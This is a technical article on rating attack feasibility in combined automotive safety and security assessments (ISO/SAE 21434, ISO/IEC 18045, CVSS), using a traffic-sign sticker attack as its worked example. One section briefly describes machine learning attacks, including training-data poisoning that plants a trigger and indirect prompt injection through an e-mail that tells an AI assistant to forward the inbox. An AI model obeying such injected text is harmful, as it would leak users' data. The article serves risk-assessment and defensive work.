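# Rating the feasibility of adversarial machine learning attacks in combined safety and security risk assessment

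## What attack feasibility means in a combined safety and security assessment

An attack feasibility rating is a judgement of how easily an attacker could carry out a particular attack on a system. Engineers combine it with a judgement of how much harm the attack could do, and use the result to decide which attacks a product has to withstand. The car industry works this way under its cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). The standard defines an attack path as the set of deliberate actions by which an attacker brings a threat about, and the path's feasibility as "the ease of successfully carrying out the corresponding set of actions".

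Many of the products under assessment now contain machine learning models, which learn their behaviour from data. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on these models. Some attacks can be carried out without breaking into the system, for example by placing a printed pattern in front of a camera. The rating scales were designed for conventional hardware and software, so a rater has to work out what factors such as "equipment" or "knowledge of the target" mean for an attack that uses a sticker.

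A combined assessment covers safety, which concerns harm from the product's faults and shortcomings, and security, which concerns deliberate harm. The two disciplines share a notion of severity but treat likelihood differently.

### Why security rates effort

Safety engineers can often estimate failure rates from counts of past failures. Manufacturers measure how often relays stick or memory cells flip across large numbers of parts, and these rates are a fair guide to future ones because the physical causes stay much the same. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) took reliability to mean the probability that a system operates without failure for a specified length of time, and asked whether security could have a similar measure. They argued that the security levels of their day reflected, at best, how extensive a system's safeguards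 were, not how well it would resist attack in use. They called their own proposal tentative. In a follow-up under the same main title, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) ran two experiments on the practical problem of measuring the effort that attackers spend and the reward they get.

The likelihood of an attack is hard to express as a rate because it depends on the attacker's choices. People design and launch attacks to cause harm, and the textbook *Schneider on Security* argues that no comparable incentive lies behind a component failure. An attacker can wait for low sun, choose the junction with the poorest view, and return with a better pattern if the first one fails. Counts of past attacks are little help in estimating a rate, because they can change quickly and a total doesn't give the rate of any particular attack. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess,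 2020) cites 51 reported incidents involving vehicles in the first quarter of 2019, an increase of more than 300% on 2018.

The same machine learning error can be a safety problem or a security problem. A developer can estimate how often a camera misreads dirty or half-hidden stop signs by driving enough representative roads. But if someone designs a sticker to cause the misreading, the frequency depends on how many people put up such stickers and where, so the developer cannot estimate it by test driving on ordinary roads.

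Security engineers therefore ask how much effort an attack takes. The reasoning was set out in EVITA, a European research project on the security of in-vehicle networks that began in 2008. In *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios*, Ruddle, Ward and colleagues (2009) made the cautious assumption that someone will carry out every attack that is possible and promises even a small benefit. Whether an attack succeeds remains uncertain, and depends on whether the attacker's capabilities exceed what the system can withstand. Ruddle and colleagues assigned a higher relative probability to attacks that take less effort, because more people can mount them. They presented this step as an assumption and had no attack frequencies to support it. A feasibility rating can therefore rank attacks by difficulty, but it does not forecast how many will happen.

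### Where the scales come from

The measure of effort is called attack potential. It comes from the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. Idrees, Roudier and Apvrille (2014), in *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint*, quoted the 2009 edition's definition, which expresses the effort in terms of the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation. The companion method, ISO/IEC 18045, leaves out motivation and uses five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. EVITA applied these factors to vehicles in 2009 and added a severity scale adapted from the draft of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. In August 2021, ISO/SAE 21434 replaced an earlier SAE document, J3061 of 2016. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), it leaves the rating method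 open and offers three examples, one of which sums the five factors. A separate project to apply the Common Criteria directly to vehicles ended because ISO and its sister body IEC disagreed about its scope, according to Krzeszewski (2024), in *Updates on Activities and Potential Future Developments in ISO/SAE 21434*. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected a supplement to ISO/SAE 21434 on assurance levels and "targeted attack feasibility" in the first quarter of 2026, but the edition in the catalogue of the German standards body, DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026), is still a draft, dated July 2026. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on a second edition to start in 2026 and take three years or more, so raters will probably use the 2021 text until near the end of the decade.

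Attack feasibility falls as attack potential rises, because a higher attack potential means that the attack requires more of the attacker.

### A TARA, using a headlamp

The security procedure in ISO/SAE 21434 is called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, note that the standard specifies what to do but not how to do it. An example is the headlamp system that Dantas and colleagues took from a draft of the standard. The lamp switches on and off in response to messages on the CAN bus, the wiring over which a car's control units communicate.

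The analyst begins with an asset, something of value with a property worth protecting. Here the asset is the CAN bus, and the property is the integrity of its messages, meaning that nobody has altered or forged them. The analyst then describes the damage scenario, which is the bad outcome for road users. In this example, the headlamp goes out while the car is travelling at night. The threat scenario is what could cause that outcome, in this case an attacker forging the message that controls the lamp.

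The impact rating measures how bad the damage scenario would be in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each rated negligible, moderate, major or severe. Dantas and colleagues rated the loss of the headlamp as major in the safety and operational categories and negligible in the financial and privacy categories.

An attack path describes the steps an attacker could take to bring about a threat scenario. One path starts at the cellular interface of the navigation unit, passes the gateway that controls access to the bus, and ends with a forged lamp message. Another starts at the diagnostic connector inside the car. Each path receives a feasibility rating of very low, low, medium or high. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* reports that in the standard's own example, when several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the scenario's rating is the highest of the path ratings.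 One easy path is then enough to give the scenario a high rating, and an analyst who overlooks that path will rate the scenario too low, however carefully they rate the others.

Impact and feasibility together determine the risk value, a whole number from 1 to 5, which analysts commonly read from a matrix. The organisation then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. Not all analysts rate impact first. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) rates feasibility first in its worked example, which is harmless because neither rating depends on the other.

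### A HARA, using the same headlamp

The hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262 does not consider attackers. The analyst asks what happens if the function goes wrong. For the headlamp, the hazard is again a sudden loss of light at night, whatever the cause.

Analysts then rate the hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries with uncertain survival or death. Exposure, from E0 to E4, describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, such as driving on an unlit road. Controllability, from C0 to C3, describes how well the driver or others involved could prevent the harm. A table in ISO 26262 maps the three ratings to an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, or to "quality management" where ordinary development practice is enough. Only the combination of S3, E4 and C3 gives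 ASIL D. The headlamp's S2 rating, combined with E3 and C2 chosen purely for illustration, gives ASIL A.

In the HARA, the analyst assumes that the lamp fails and does not estimate how often. Failure rates come in later, as targets the design has to meet. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 gives a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. A TARA has no later stage in which somebody measures the attack rate, so the feasibility rating alone has to account for likelihood.

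### Where the two meet

They meet at severity. The only normative reference in ISO/SAE 21434, that is, the only outside document whose content counts as part of its requirements, is Part 3 of ISO 26262, which contains the HARA. Analysts must derive the safety part of the impact rating from it, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain. The usual pairing is this:

| Severity in the HARA | Injuries | Safety impact in the TARA |
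|---|---|---|
| S0 | none | negligible |
| S1 | light or moderate | moderate |
| S2 | severe, survival probable | major |
| S3 | life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal | severe |

Exposure carries over less well because it assumes that dangerous situations come about by chance, whereas an attacker can choose the situation. Controllability keeps its meaning, since a driver may be able to brake regardless of who or what caused the danger. For threats to safety, Ruddle and colleagues likewise combined severity and attack probability with controllability and left out exposure. They also added a severity class, above the top of the ISO scale, for fatal injuries across several vehicles, because an attack can affect more than one car.

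Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, ran the safety and security procedures side by side on the camera perception of a self-driving car. They defined the system once for both, then listed hazards next to threats. In the safety assessment, they gave misclassification caused by crafted inputs the worst controllability class, because highly automated cars have no driver to fall back on. In the security assessment, they rated a sticker attack that makes a vehicle look like empty road as medium in feasibility, because the attacker has to get physically close, and the poisoning of training images as high, because they considered injection easy. They justify each rating in a few words and acknowledge that the levels rest on their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts. Another team could well reverse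 the ranking of the two attacks, since training images are much harder to poison when a carmaker collects and labels them itself than when it takes them from the internet.

### The attacks and the attacker's access

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Four classes of attack are relevant here.

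In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. For example, specially made glasses can make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for another person. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data. They might upload pictures of stop signs to a public image collection, each with a small yellow square on the sign and the label "speed limit". A model trained on the collection may then misread any stop sign with such a square but read all others correctly.

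In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by using its answers. For example, they might send thousands of pictures to a commercial recognition service and train their own model on the replies. This harms no road user directly, but it can be a step on an attack path that does. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a language model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The text may come straight from the attacker or, in the indirect form that Cisco describes, through a third-party channel. For example, an e-mail could contain a hidden line that instructs an AI office assistant to forward the inbox.

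Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, such as its architecture and learned parameters, and can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge. Some black-box attackers have query access, meaning they can submit inputs and observe the outputs. Those without it prepare the attack on a substitute model that they own or train, and rely on transferability, the tendency of an input built against one model to fool another.

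### The running example

A car uses a camera function to recognise traffic signs and brakes automatically when the function detects a stop sign. An attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign, the function fails to detect the sign, and the car enters the junction without braking. Vassilev and colleagues count stop signs misclassified as speed limit signs among the well-known cases of adversarial inputs, so the scenario is plausible. The example describes no particular vehicle, and all ratings for it, here and later, are illustrative.

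In the terms of a TARA, the asset is the output of the sign recognition and the property at stake is its integrity. The road sign is not the asset, since ISO/SAE 21434 covers the electrical and electronic systems of the vehicle and the sign stands outside them. The damage scenario is a collision with crossing traffic. In the threat scenario, an attacker manipulates what the camera sees, and the function loses a sign that is really there. The attack path has five steps:

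1. The attacker obtains a model to work on, either the one in the car or a substitute.
2. Using that model, the attacker computes a pattern that hides a stop sign from it at various distances, angles and light conditions.
3. The attacker prints the pattern as a sticker.
4. The attacker goes to a chosen junction and puts the sticker on the sign.
5. A car with the camera function approaches, the function reports no stop sign, and the car does not brake.

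On the headlamp's attack path, the attacker had to get past a gateway and forge a message. Here the attacker touches no part of the car, and every electronic component works as designed. The weakness is the model's sensitivity to certain patterns. ISO/SAE 21434 defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic" that can lead to undesirable behaviour, which includes this sensitivity, although the standard gives only conventional examples, such as design flaws and outdated cryptographic algorithms.

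In the HARA, the hazard is that the car fails to brake before a junction where other traffic has right of way. The severity is S3 because a side-on collision at ordinary road speed can kill, so the safety impact in the TARA is severe. The severity would be the same if dirt on the sign had caused the error. An attentive driver does not change it either, because the chance that the driver brakes in time is rated under controllability.

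## The rating schemes and how their scores are computed

To compute an attack potential score for an attack path, the rater judges what the attacker needs under each of the five factors of ISO/IEC 18045, looks up the points in a table and adds them. One of the three example approaches in Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 uses nearly the same table. The other two are quicker and can rate the same attack very differently.

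### The five factors

The Common Criteria organisations also publish the manual under their own name. According to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024), that version has the same content as the 2022 ISO/IEC text. The left-hand column of points below comes from Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022). The right-hand column follows the copies of Annex G in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023).

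| Factor | Points in ISO/IEC 18045 | Points in ISO/SAE 21434, Annex G |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 2 weeks 2; 1 month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 | up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 1 month 4; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 | the same |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 | public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
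| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: not exploitable | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 | the same |

Elapsed time covers the whole attack: finding the weakness, developing a method and carrying it out.

Expertise means general skill with a type of product or attack. A proficient attacker is familiar with the security behavior of such products, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only when separate steps of an attack need expert skill in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Several proficient people working together are still rated proficient.

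Knowledge of the target is information about the particular product. The developer shares restricted information with partners under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive information stays within particular teams at the developer, and only a few individuals have critical information. If an attack needs several kinds of information, the rater scores the most closely guarded one.

The window of opportunity combines the length of access with the number of samples of the product that the attack uses up. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten samples, "moderate" means less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples, and "difficult" means anything beyond either limit. "None" applies when the attacker cannot get enough access, for example because a key changes every week and the attack takes two weeks. An attack path rated "none" gets no score under ISO/IEC 18045. In the copy by Unger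 and colleagues, "none" shares the 10 points of "difficult", so a rater using that copy could score a path that nobody can complete.

Standard equipment includes downloads and simple attack scripts. Specialised equipment takes some effort to obtain, and Common Criteria gives power analysis tools and several hundred networked PCs as examples. Bespoke equipment is specially made, very expensive, or subject to controls on its distribution.

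The factors affect each other. An expert may need less time than a proficient attacker, and a better tool can replace skill. A rater should therefore choose one realistic way to carry out the attack before assigning points. Otherwise, the rater might combine the shortest time from one version of the attack with the cheapest equipment from another, and so rate an attack that nobody can perform.

### From the sum to a level

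Both standards divide the sum at the same points, except that ISO/SAE 21434 merges the two lowest bands.

| Sum | Attack potential (ISO/IEC 18045) | Attack feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | high |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | high |
| 14–19 | Moderate | medium |
| 20–24 | High | low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | very low |

The word "high" has opposite meanings in the two right-hand columns. An attack that scores 22 points requires a High attack potential, so its feasibility is low.

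In a Common Criteria evaluation, the sum determines whether a product passes. The developer claims one of five grades of vulnerability analysis, and the top grade, AVA_VAN.5, means the product withstands attackers with High attack potential. If the evaluator breaks such a product with an attack rated at 21 points, the evaluation fails. A TARA has no such pass mark, and the band is an input to the risk value.

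Common Criteria gives the example of a terminal with a pass number. In the worst case, the user has chosen four different digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 such numbers, but the system rejects running sequences, which leaves 5,026. An attacker can try 60 numbers an hour without locking the terminal and needs 2,513 attempts on average, which takes about 42 hours. A layman can do this with standard equipment and no inside knowledge. The manual gives a total of 1, which it describes as below Basic. By its own tables, however, the time and the easy access score 1 each, which makes 2, and the Basic band starts at 0. The error is harmless for a terminal this weak, but it would be harder to spot in an assessment that recorded only the total. Raters should therefore write down the points for every factor.

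The manual describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and allows adjustments to suit the technology. Near a boundary, the evaluator may choose an intermediate value. For example, an attack that uses up twenty samples could score between 1 and 4 for window of opportunity. The table does not account for luck, so an evaluator may justify a different rating when an attack's success depends on an unlikely coincidence. It also rates weaknesses one at a time, although one may make another easier to exploit. A separate table for deep-learning image recognition, ISO/IEC 25959, is in preparation, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG 3 Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2026).

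A fourth edition of ISO/IEC 18045 appeared in May 2026. ISO (2026) lists three main changes in the foreword: alignment with the revised ISO/IEC 15408 series, updated terminology, and updated work units (an evaluator's individual tasks). The list does not mention the attack potential table, but it is too general to rule out a change there. The values above are from the 2022 edition, so anyone citing the new edition, which ISO lists as free, should check them against its Annex B.

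### Finding an attack and repeating it

ISO/IEC 18045 gives a single score to the effort of breaking a product for the first time and the effort of repeating the attack from published instructions, although the first may take months and the second an afternoon. Smartcard evaluators score the two separately, using a refinement in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure devices, refers to the same method.

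Identification is the effort needed to create the attack and demonstrate that it works. It produces a script with step-by-step instructions. Exploitation is the effort needed to repeat the attack on another unit using that script, and the evaluator assumes that a different attacker does this. Each phase receives its own points, and the final score is their sum. The points for elapsed time are as follows.

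| Time needed | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| under a day | 1 | 3 |
| under a week | 2 | 4 |
| under a month | 3 | 6 |
| over a month | 5 | 8 |
| over four months, with a documented justification | 6 | 10 |

An attack that takes three weeks to work out and half a day to repeat scores 3 + 3 = 6 for time. If every repetition also took three weeks, it would score 3 + 6 = 9. Time counts for more in the exploitation column because every later attacker has to spend it again.

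By the same reasoning, exploitation scores zero if the first attacker extracts a master key that all units share, since the script already contains the key. Likewise, the effort of inventing a new type of attack counts only until a date that the certification body sets, after which evaluators treat the technique as available. ENISA describes the full sharing of scripts as a worst case, because rival criminal groups may well not share their methods.

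*Automotive Hardware Attacks* points out that ISO/SAE 21434 does not score the first attacker separately from those who follow. A TARA has one score per attack path, so the rater has to decide which of the two it describes. Two teams that agree on every technical fact can still give different ratings because they had different attackers in mind.

### The attack potential approach in Annex G

ISO/SAE 21434 omits most of the steps in the ISO/IEC 18045 time scale. An attack that takes up to one month scores 4 points for time, and one that takes between one and six months scores 17. Suppose an attack requires an expert, specialised equipment and only public information, on a unit the attacker owns. If it takes 30 days, it scores 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 and its feasibility is medium. If it takes 35 days, it scores 17 + 6 + 4 = 27 and its feasibility drops past low to very low. On the ISO/IEC 18045 scale,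 the longer attack would score 7 for time and 17 in total, which is still Moderate. Few raters can estimate an attack's duration to within a week, so a path near the one-month limit is worth scoring with both time values.

Some published copies of the automotive table give 10 points for up to six months instead of 17. Both copies used above give 17, as does ISO/IEC 18045, which gives 10 for three months. The most likely explanation is that someone kept the 10 when merging the monthly steps, although the origin of the differing copies is uncertain. If an attack takes a proficient attacker up to six months and scores no points for the other factors, it totals 13 (high feasibility) when six months is worth 10 points and 20 (low feasibility) when it is worth 17. A rater reusing an older assessment should first check which value it used.

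Another difficulty is the width of the "high" band, which covers 14 possible totals, against six for medium and five for low. An attack that a layman completes in an afternoon with a downloaded tool scores 0. One that takes an expert a month and requires documents under a non-disclosure agreement scores 4 + 6 + 3 = 13. Both are rated high, so a countermeasure that turned the first attack into the second would not improve the rating. Recording the sum next to the rating at least shows such progress.

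Attack paths usually have several steps, which raters combine in different ways. Under ISO/IEC 18045, the rater scores the path as a whole, using the highest level of expertise and of knowledge that any step requires. Unger and colleagues instead add the totals of steps that an attacker has to complete together, which gives 22 points and a low feasibility in their example. Adding counts the same attacker more than once. Two steps that each need an expert would contribute 12 points for expertise, although the table allows at most 8, even for experts in different fields. Adding therefore makes an attack appear harder when an analyst divides its path into more steps.

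The values in Annex G are only examples, so an organisation can restore the monthly steps or split the "high" band, as long as it states the scale it uses and does not compare its sums with those from another scale.

### The CVSS-based and attack-vector-based approaches

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of single vulnerabilities. Annex G borrows only the part that describes how easy a vulnerability is to exploit, because a TARA rates impact separately. The rater chooses a level for each of four metrics and multiplies their weights:

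E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

The weights come from version 3.1 of CVSS.

| Metric | Weights |
|---|---|
| V, attack vector (where the attacker has to be) | network 0.85; adjacent 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.20 |
| C, attack complexity (whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control) | low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| P, privileges required (access rights the attacker needs beforehand) | none 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
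| U, user interaction (whether somebody else has to do something) | none 0.85; required 0.62 |

CVSS has a second, higher pair of weights for low and high privileges, but they depend on a metric called scope, which Annex G omits. Bergler (2023) reproduces this part of the annex in a software model and gives the thresholds for E: 2.96 to 3.89 is high, 2.00 to 2.95 medium, 1.06 to 1.99 low, and 0.12 to 1.05 very low.

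Only one of the 48 possible combinations of the four metrics is rated "high". It is an attack over a network with low complexity, no privileges required and no user interaction, for which E is 3.89. If the same attack requires user interaction, such as a click, E falls to 2.84 and the rating to medium. In the attack potential approach, by contrast, "high" is the widest of the three upper bands.

In the attack-vector-based approach, the analyst reads the rating directly from V alone. This requires very little information, so the analyst can apply it before much of the design exists. The table below compares its ratings with the highest ratings the CVSS formula allows for the same vector, using the maximum values of E from *Automotive Hardware Attacks*.

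| Attack vector | Rating from the vector alone | Highest possible E | Highest CVSS-based rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | high | 3.89 | high |
| Adjacent (same local network or radio range) | medium | 2.84 | medium |
| Local | low | 2.52 | medium |
| Physical | very low | 0.91 | very low |

Neither approach measures the time, equipment or inside knowledge an attack requires. An attack that requires touching the device gets a very low feasibility rating in both, however easy it is.

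### A voltage glitch under all three approaches

A car's control unit normally prevents anyone without authorisation from reading out its software. In a voltage glitch attack, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's power supply so that the processor skips the authorisation check and the software can be read out. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* derives factor levels for this attack from published cases, including one in which the read-out took about three days, and assumes that the unit has no specific countermeasures.

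Under the attack-vector-based approach, the feasibility is very low because the attack vector is physical. Under the CVSS-based approach, the attack complexity is also considered, and it is high. The attacker needs neither privileges nor help from a user. This gives E = 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52, so the feasibility is again very low.

The attack potential approach gives other results, and they depend on who the attacker is.

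| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker, with a unit of their own | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 14 | medium |
| Follower, with a unit of their own | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | high |
| Follower who works in a repair shop | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | high |
| Follower who attacks a stranger's car | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 18 | medium |

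Publishing the method lowers the score by six points, three for time and three for expertise. The window of opportunity then adds up to ten points, although the chip is the same in every row. For a related attack, which uses electromagnetic pulses to defeat the check on the unit's start-up software or updates, the corresponding sums are 27, 11, 15 and 21, so this one attack receives all four possible ratings. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* also cites Greiner and colleagues, who report from within the industry that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently. The extra detail of the attack potential approach is therefore useful only if analysts state which attacker and what kind of access they assume.

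The approaches can also rank two attacks differently. The headlamp path through the car's cellular interface is a network attack, so its feasibility is high under the attack-vector-based approach. With high complexity, no privileges and no user interaction, E is 2.22, which is medium. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack takes up to six months and requires experts in two different fields, with restricted documents, unlimited access to a car of their own and specialised equipment. The attack potential is then 17 + 8 + 3 + 0 + 4 = 32, and the feasibility is very low. An organisation that used either of the quicker approaches would deal with the cellular path first, whereas one that summed the five factors would start with the voltage glitch.

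## Rating one adversarial attack under each scheme

The voltage glitch's rating depended on which attacker the rater had in mind. With the stop-sign sticker, raters can also disagree about access, because the attacker handles a road sign and never touches the car. The sticker attack's feasibility can therefore be rated very low, low or medium. All values given for it below are illustrative.

### The sticker under the three approaches

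In the attack-vector-based approach, the rater decides only where the attacker has to be. One rater may reason that the attacker has to handle the sign and choose "physical", which gives a very low feasibility. Another may reason that the sticker affects the camera from the roadside, some metres away, and choose "adjacent" as the closest category, which gives a medium feasibility.

The CVSS-based approach adds metrics for privileges required, user interaction and attack complexity. Privileges required is "none" because the attacker needs no access rights in the car. User interaction is also "none", since drivers approach junctions anyway. Complexity is "high" because the attacker does not control the light, the weather or the angle at which a car approaches. With physical access, E = 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52, which rates as very low. If the roadside counts as adjacent, 0.62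 replaces 0.20 and E is 1.62, which rates as low.

For the attack potential approach, assume an expert who has obtained design data for the sign recognition function.

| Factor | Level | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 month | 4 | computing, printing and testing the pattern |
| Expertise | expert | 6 | the attacker understands the algorithms and adapts the method to this model |
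| Knowledge of the target | confidential | 7 | the model's architecture and parameters stay within a few teams at the developer |
| Window of opportunity | easy | 1 | the attacker needs a few minutes at a public sign |
| Equipment | specialised | 4 | a computer with powerful graphics processors (GPUs) and a comparable camera for trials |

The sum is 22, so the feasibility is low. This sum is the baseline for the example, and it falls if the attacker doesn't need the design data or can use public tools.

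| Approach | Sticker as physical access | Roadside as adjacent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | very low | medium |
| CVSS, high complexity | 0.52, very low | 1.62, low |
| CVSS, low complexity | 0.91, very low | 2.84, medium |
| Attack potential | 22, low | 22, low |

The row for low complexity applies if the rater believes that the pattern works in all ordinary conditions.

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) rates a different attack, in which false sensor data on a car's internal network steers the car out of its lane while the reported position looks normal. For an attacker with the design data, it gives 4 points for time, 6 for expertise and 7 for knowledge, the same as for the sticker, plus 4 for the window and 0 for equipment. The total of 21 is similar to the sticker's and also means low feasibility. ud din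 and Ahmed then built a version that needs only recorded network traffic. In simulation it pushed the car just as far off course, about 1.25 metres, but it scored 8, which means high feasibility. Knowledge accounts for 7 of the 13 points lost, and time and expertise for 3 each. A low rating can depend on the assumption that the attacker needs the design data, and the rater should state that assumption next to the total.

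### Why access metrics do not fit the sticker

In the attack-vector-based approach, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe it, the feasibility rating rises with the logical and physical distance between the attacker and the item. This makes sense for a network attack, which people anywhere in the world can attempt, while someone who has to open a control unit must first get to it.

No single distance describes the access needed for the sticker attack. The attacker has to be close to the sign to put up the sticker, but never has to be near the car and may be in another country when it arrives. The sticker is then a few metres from the camera.

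A sticker can also affect more cars than opening a control unit, which usually gives access to that unit alone. The sticker acts on every passing car with the same function, but only at one junction, so rating it as a network attack would overstate its reach. "Adjacent" is the best match, but only by analogy, because CVSS uses the word for a shared local network or radio range.

Another problem is that a camera has to accept light from whatever is in front of it, so the attacker has no barrier to overcome there. The difficulty lies in making a pattern that works. Attack complexity is the only metric in either approach that reflects this difficulty, and it has just two levels. Physical closeness led Pavlitska and colleagues to rate their sticker attack as medium, but it would lead a rater using the attack vector to rate it very low.

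### What carries over from hardware attacks

Breier and Hou point out in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that the two quicker approaches rate every physical attack very low by definition, so an open debug port that exposes a key shared by the whole fleet gets the same rating as a key inside a tested security chip. In the standard's example matrix, a very low feasibility gives a risk value of at most 2. An organisation that acts only on values of 3 or more, a threshold they consider common, would not fix the open port. The same limits apply to the sticker once a rater classes it as physical, and no evidence about the model could raise its feasibility rating.

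The attack potential approach, by contrast, can give the same attack path any of the four ratings, as the electromagnetic attack on a control unit showed. In the hardware examples, publishing the method is enough to change the sum by up to 16 points.

Several of the paper's rules for rating hardware attacks also apply to adversarial inputs. Breier and Hou rate a step assuming the attacker is repeating a known attack, unless evidence shows that each unit requires new preparatory work. For the sticker, this depends on whether the same printed pattern works on the next car. They also consider an attacker who buys a unit of the same type on the parts market and studies it without a time limit. Someone preparing a sticker could do this with a camera unit from a scrapped car. They treat a very low rating as a claim that the implementation resists attack, and they give no credit for that resistance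 without evidence. The same rule applies to a sign recognition model, because its robustness can't be determined from an architecture diagram either.

Under their rule about competing paths, one path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and requires no more of the attacker on any of the five factors. A layman can unscrew the stop sign in a few minutes with a spanner. If the car relies on its camera alone, it then enters the junction just as it would with the sticker, so the sticker path adds nothing to the risk of a collision. A team that disagrees has to name damage that only the sticker can do. It could argue that a sign with a sticker, which people can still read, may stay in place for weeks and endanger many more cars than a missing sign, which soon attracts attention.

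The analogy is also limited because an extracted shared key keeps working, whereas the sticker has to fool the camera again on every approach and may fail in rain. Breier and Hou state that sensor spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) needs its own interpretation of feasibility. They also cite a study by Schröder and Breier on machine learning models in automated driving, which concluded that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort. This objection applies to any sum of factors, including the total of 22. A rater can at least record the five values separately so that a reviewer can see which of them produced the total.

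### A camera review without elapsed time

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on vehicle cameras, applied the attack potential approach to the 38 published attacks in their table. They kept the standard's points for expertise and equipment and its bands, but changed the other three factors:

- They left out elapsed time because most of the attacks exploit characteristics of the hardware, which in their view distorts the factor's meaning.
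- They took knowledge of the target from the threat model in each paper, with 0 points for black-box, 5 for grey-box (partial knowledge) and 11 for white-box attacks.
- They read the window of opportunity as the distance at which the original researchers had tested the attack. A range of up to 100 metres scores 0, up to 10 metres 1, and up to 1 metre 4. Attacks that work only within 10 centimetres score 10, and so do remote attacks.

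The reason for omitting time is weak, since finding and exploiting a quirk of an image sensor also takes time. Kühr and colleagues say the factor covers the time to "develop and apply a mitigation", but in the standard it covers the time to develop the exploit, so they may have misread the standard.

Omitting time lowers the highest possible sum from 57 to 38, but the bands don't change, so the omission can only raise feasibility ratings. Without its 4 points for time, the sticker attack drops from 22 to 18 and its feasibility becomes medium. The review's higher value for white-box knowledge, 11 instead of 7, happens to bring the sum back to 22. A black-box version has no such increase to offset the missing time. With an expert, specialised equipment and a range of up to 10 metres, it scores 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 11, which is high feasibility, whether the preparation took a day or half a year.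 Counting half a year would add 17 points and make its feasibility very low.

Kühr and colleagues combined feasibility with impact and rated 13 attacks as low risk, 12 as medium and 13 as high. Of the 14 attacks through the physical scene, five were rated high. These five use projected images, lasers or bright light, and all are black-box. A sticker attack on object detectors was rated low, largely because it requires white-box knowledge. The ranking thus depends heavily on how much the attacker must know about the model, which Kühr and colleagues took from each paper's assumptions. They also left general work on printed adversarial patterns to other surveys, so their table provides little information about stickers as a class.

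A remote attack is the most feasible kind under the attack-vector-based approach, but Kühr and colleagues' distance scale gives it the maximum of 10 points, which lowers its feasibility rating. This fits their observation that an attacker who alters digital images often has to break into the car's computers first.

### Inconsistent ratings in practice

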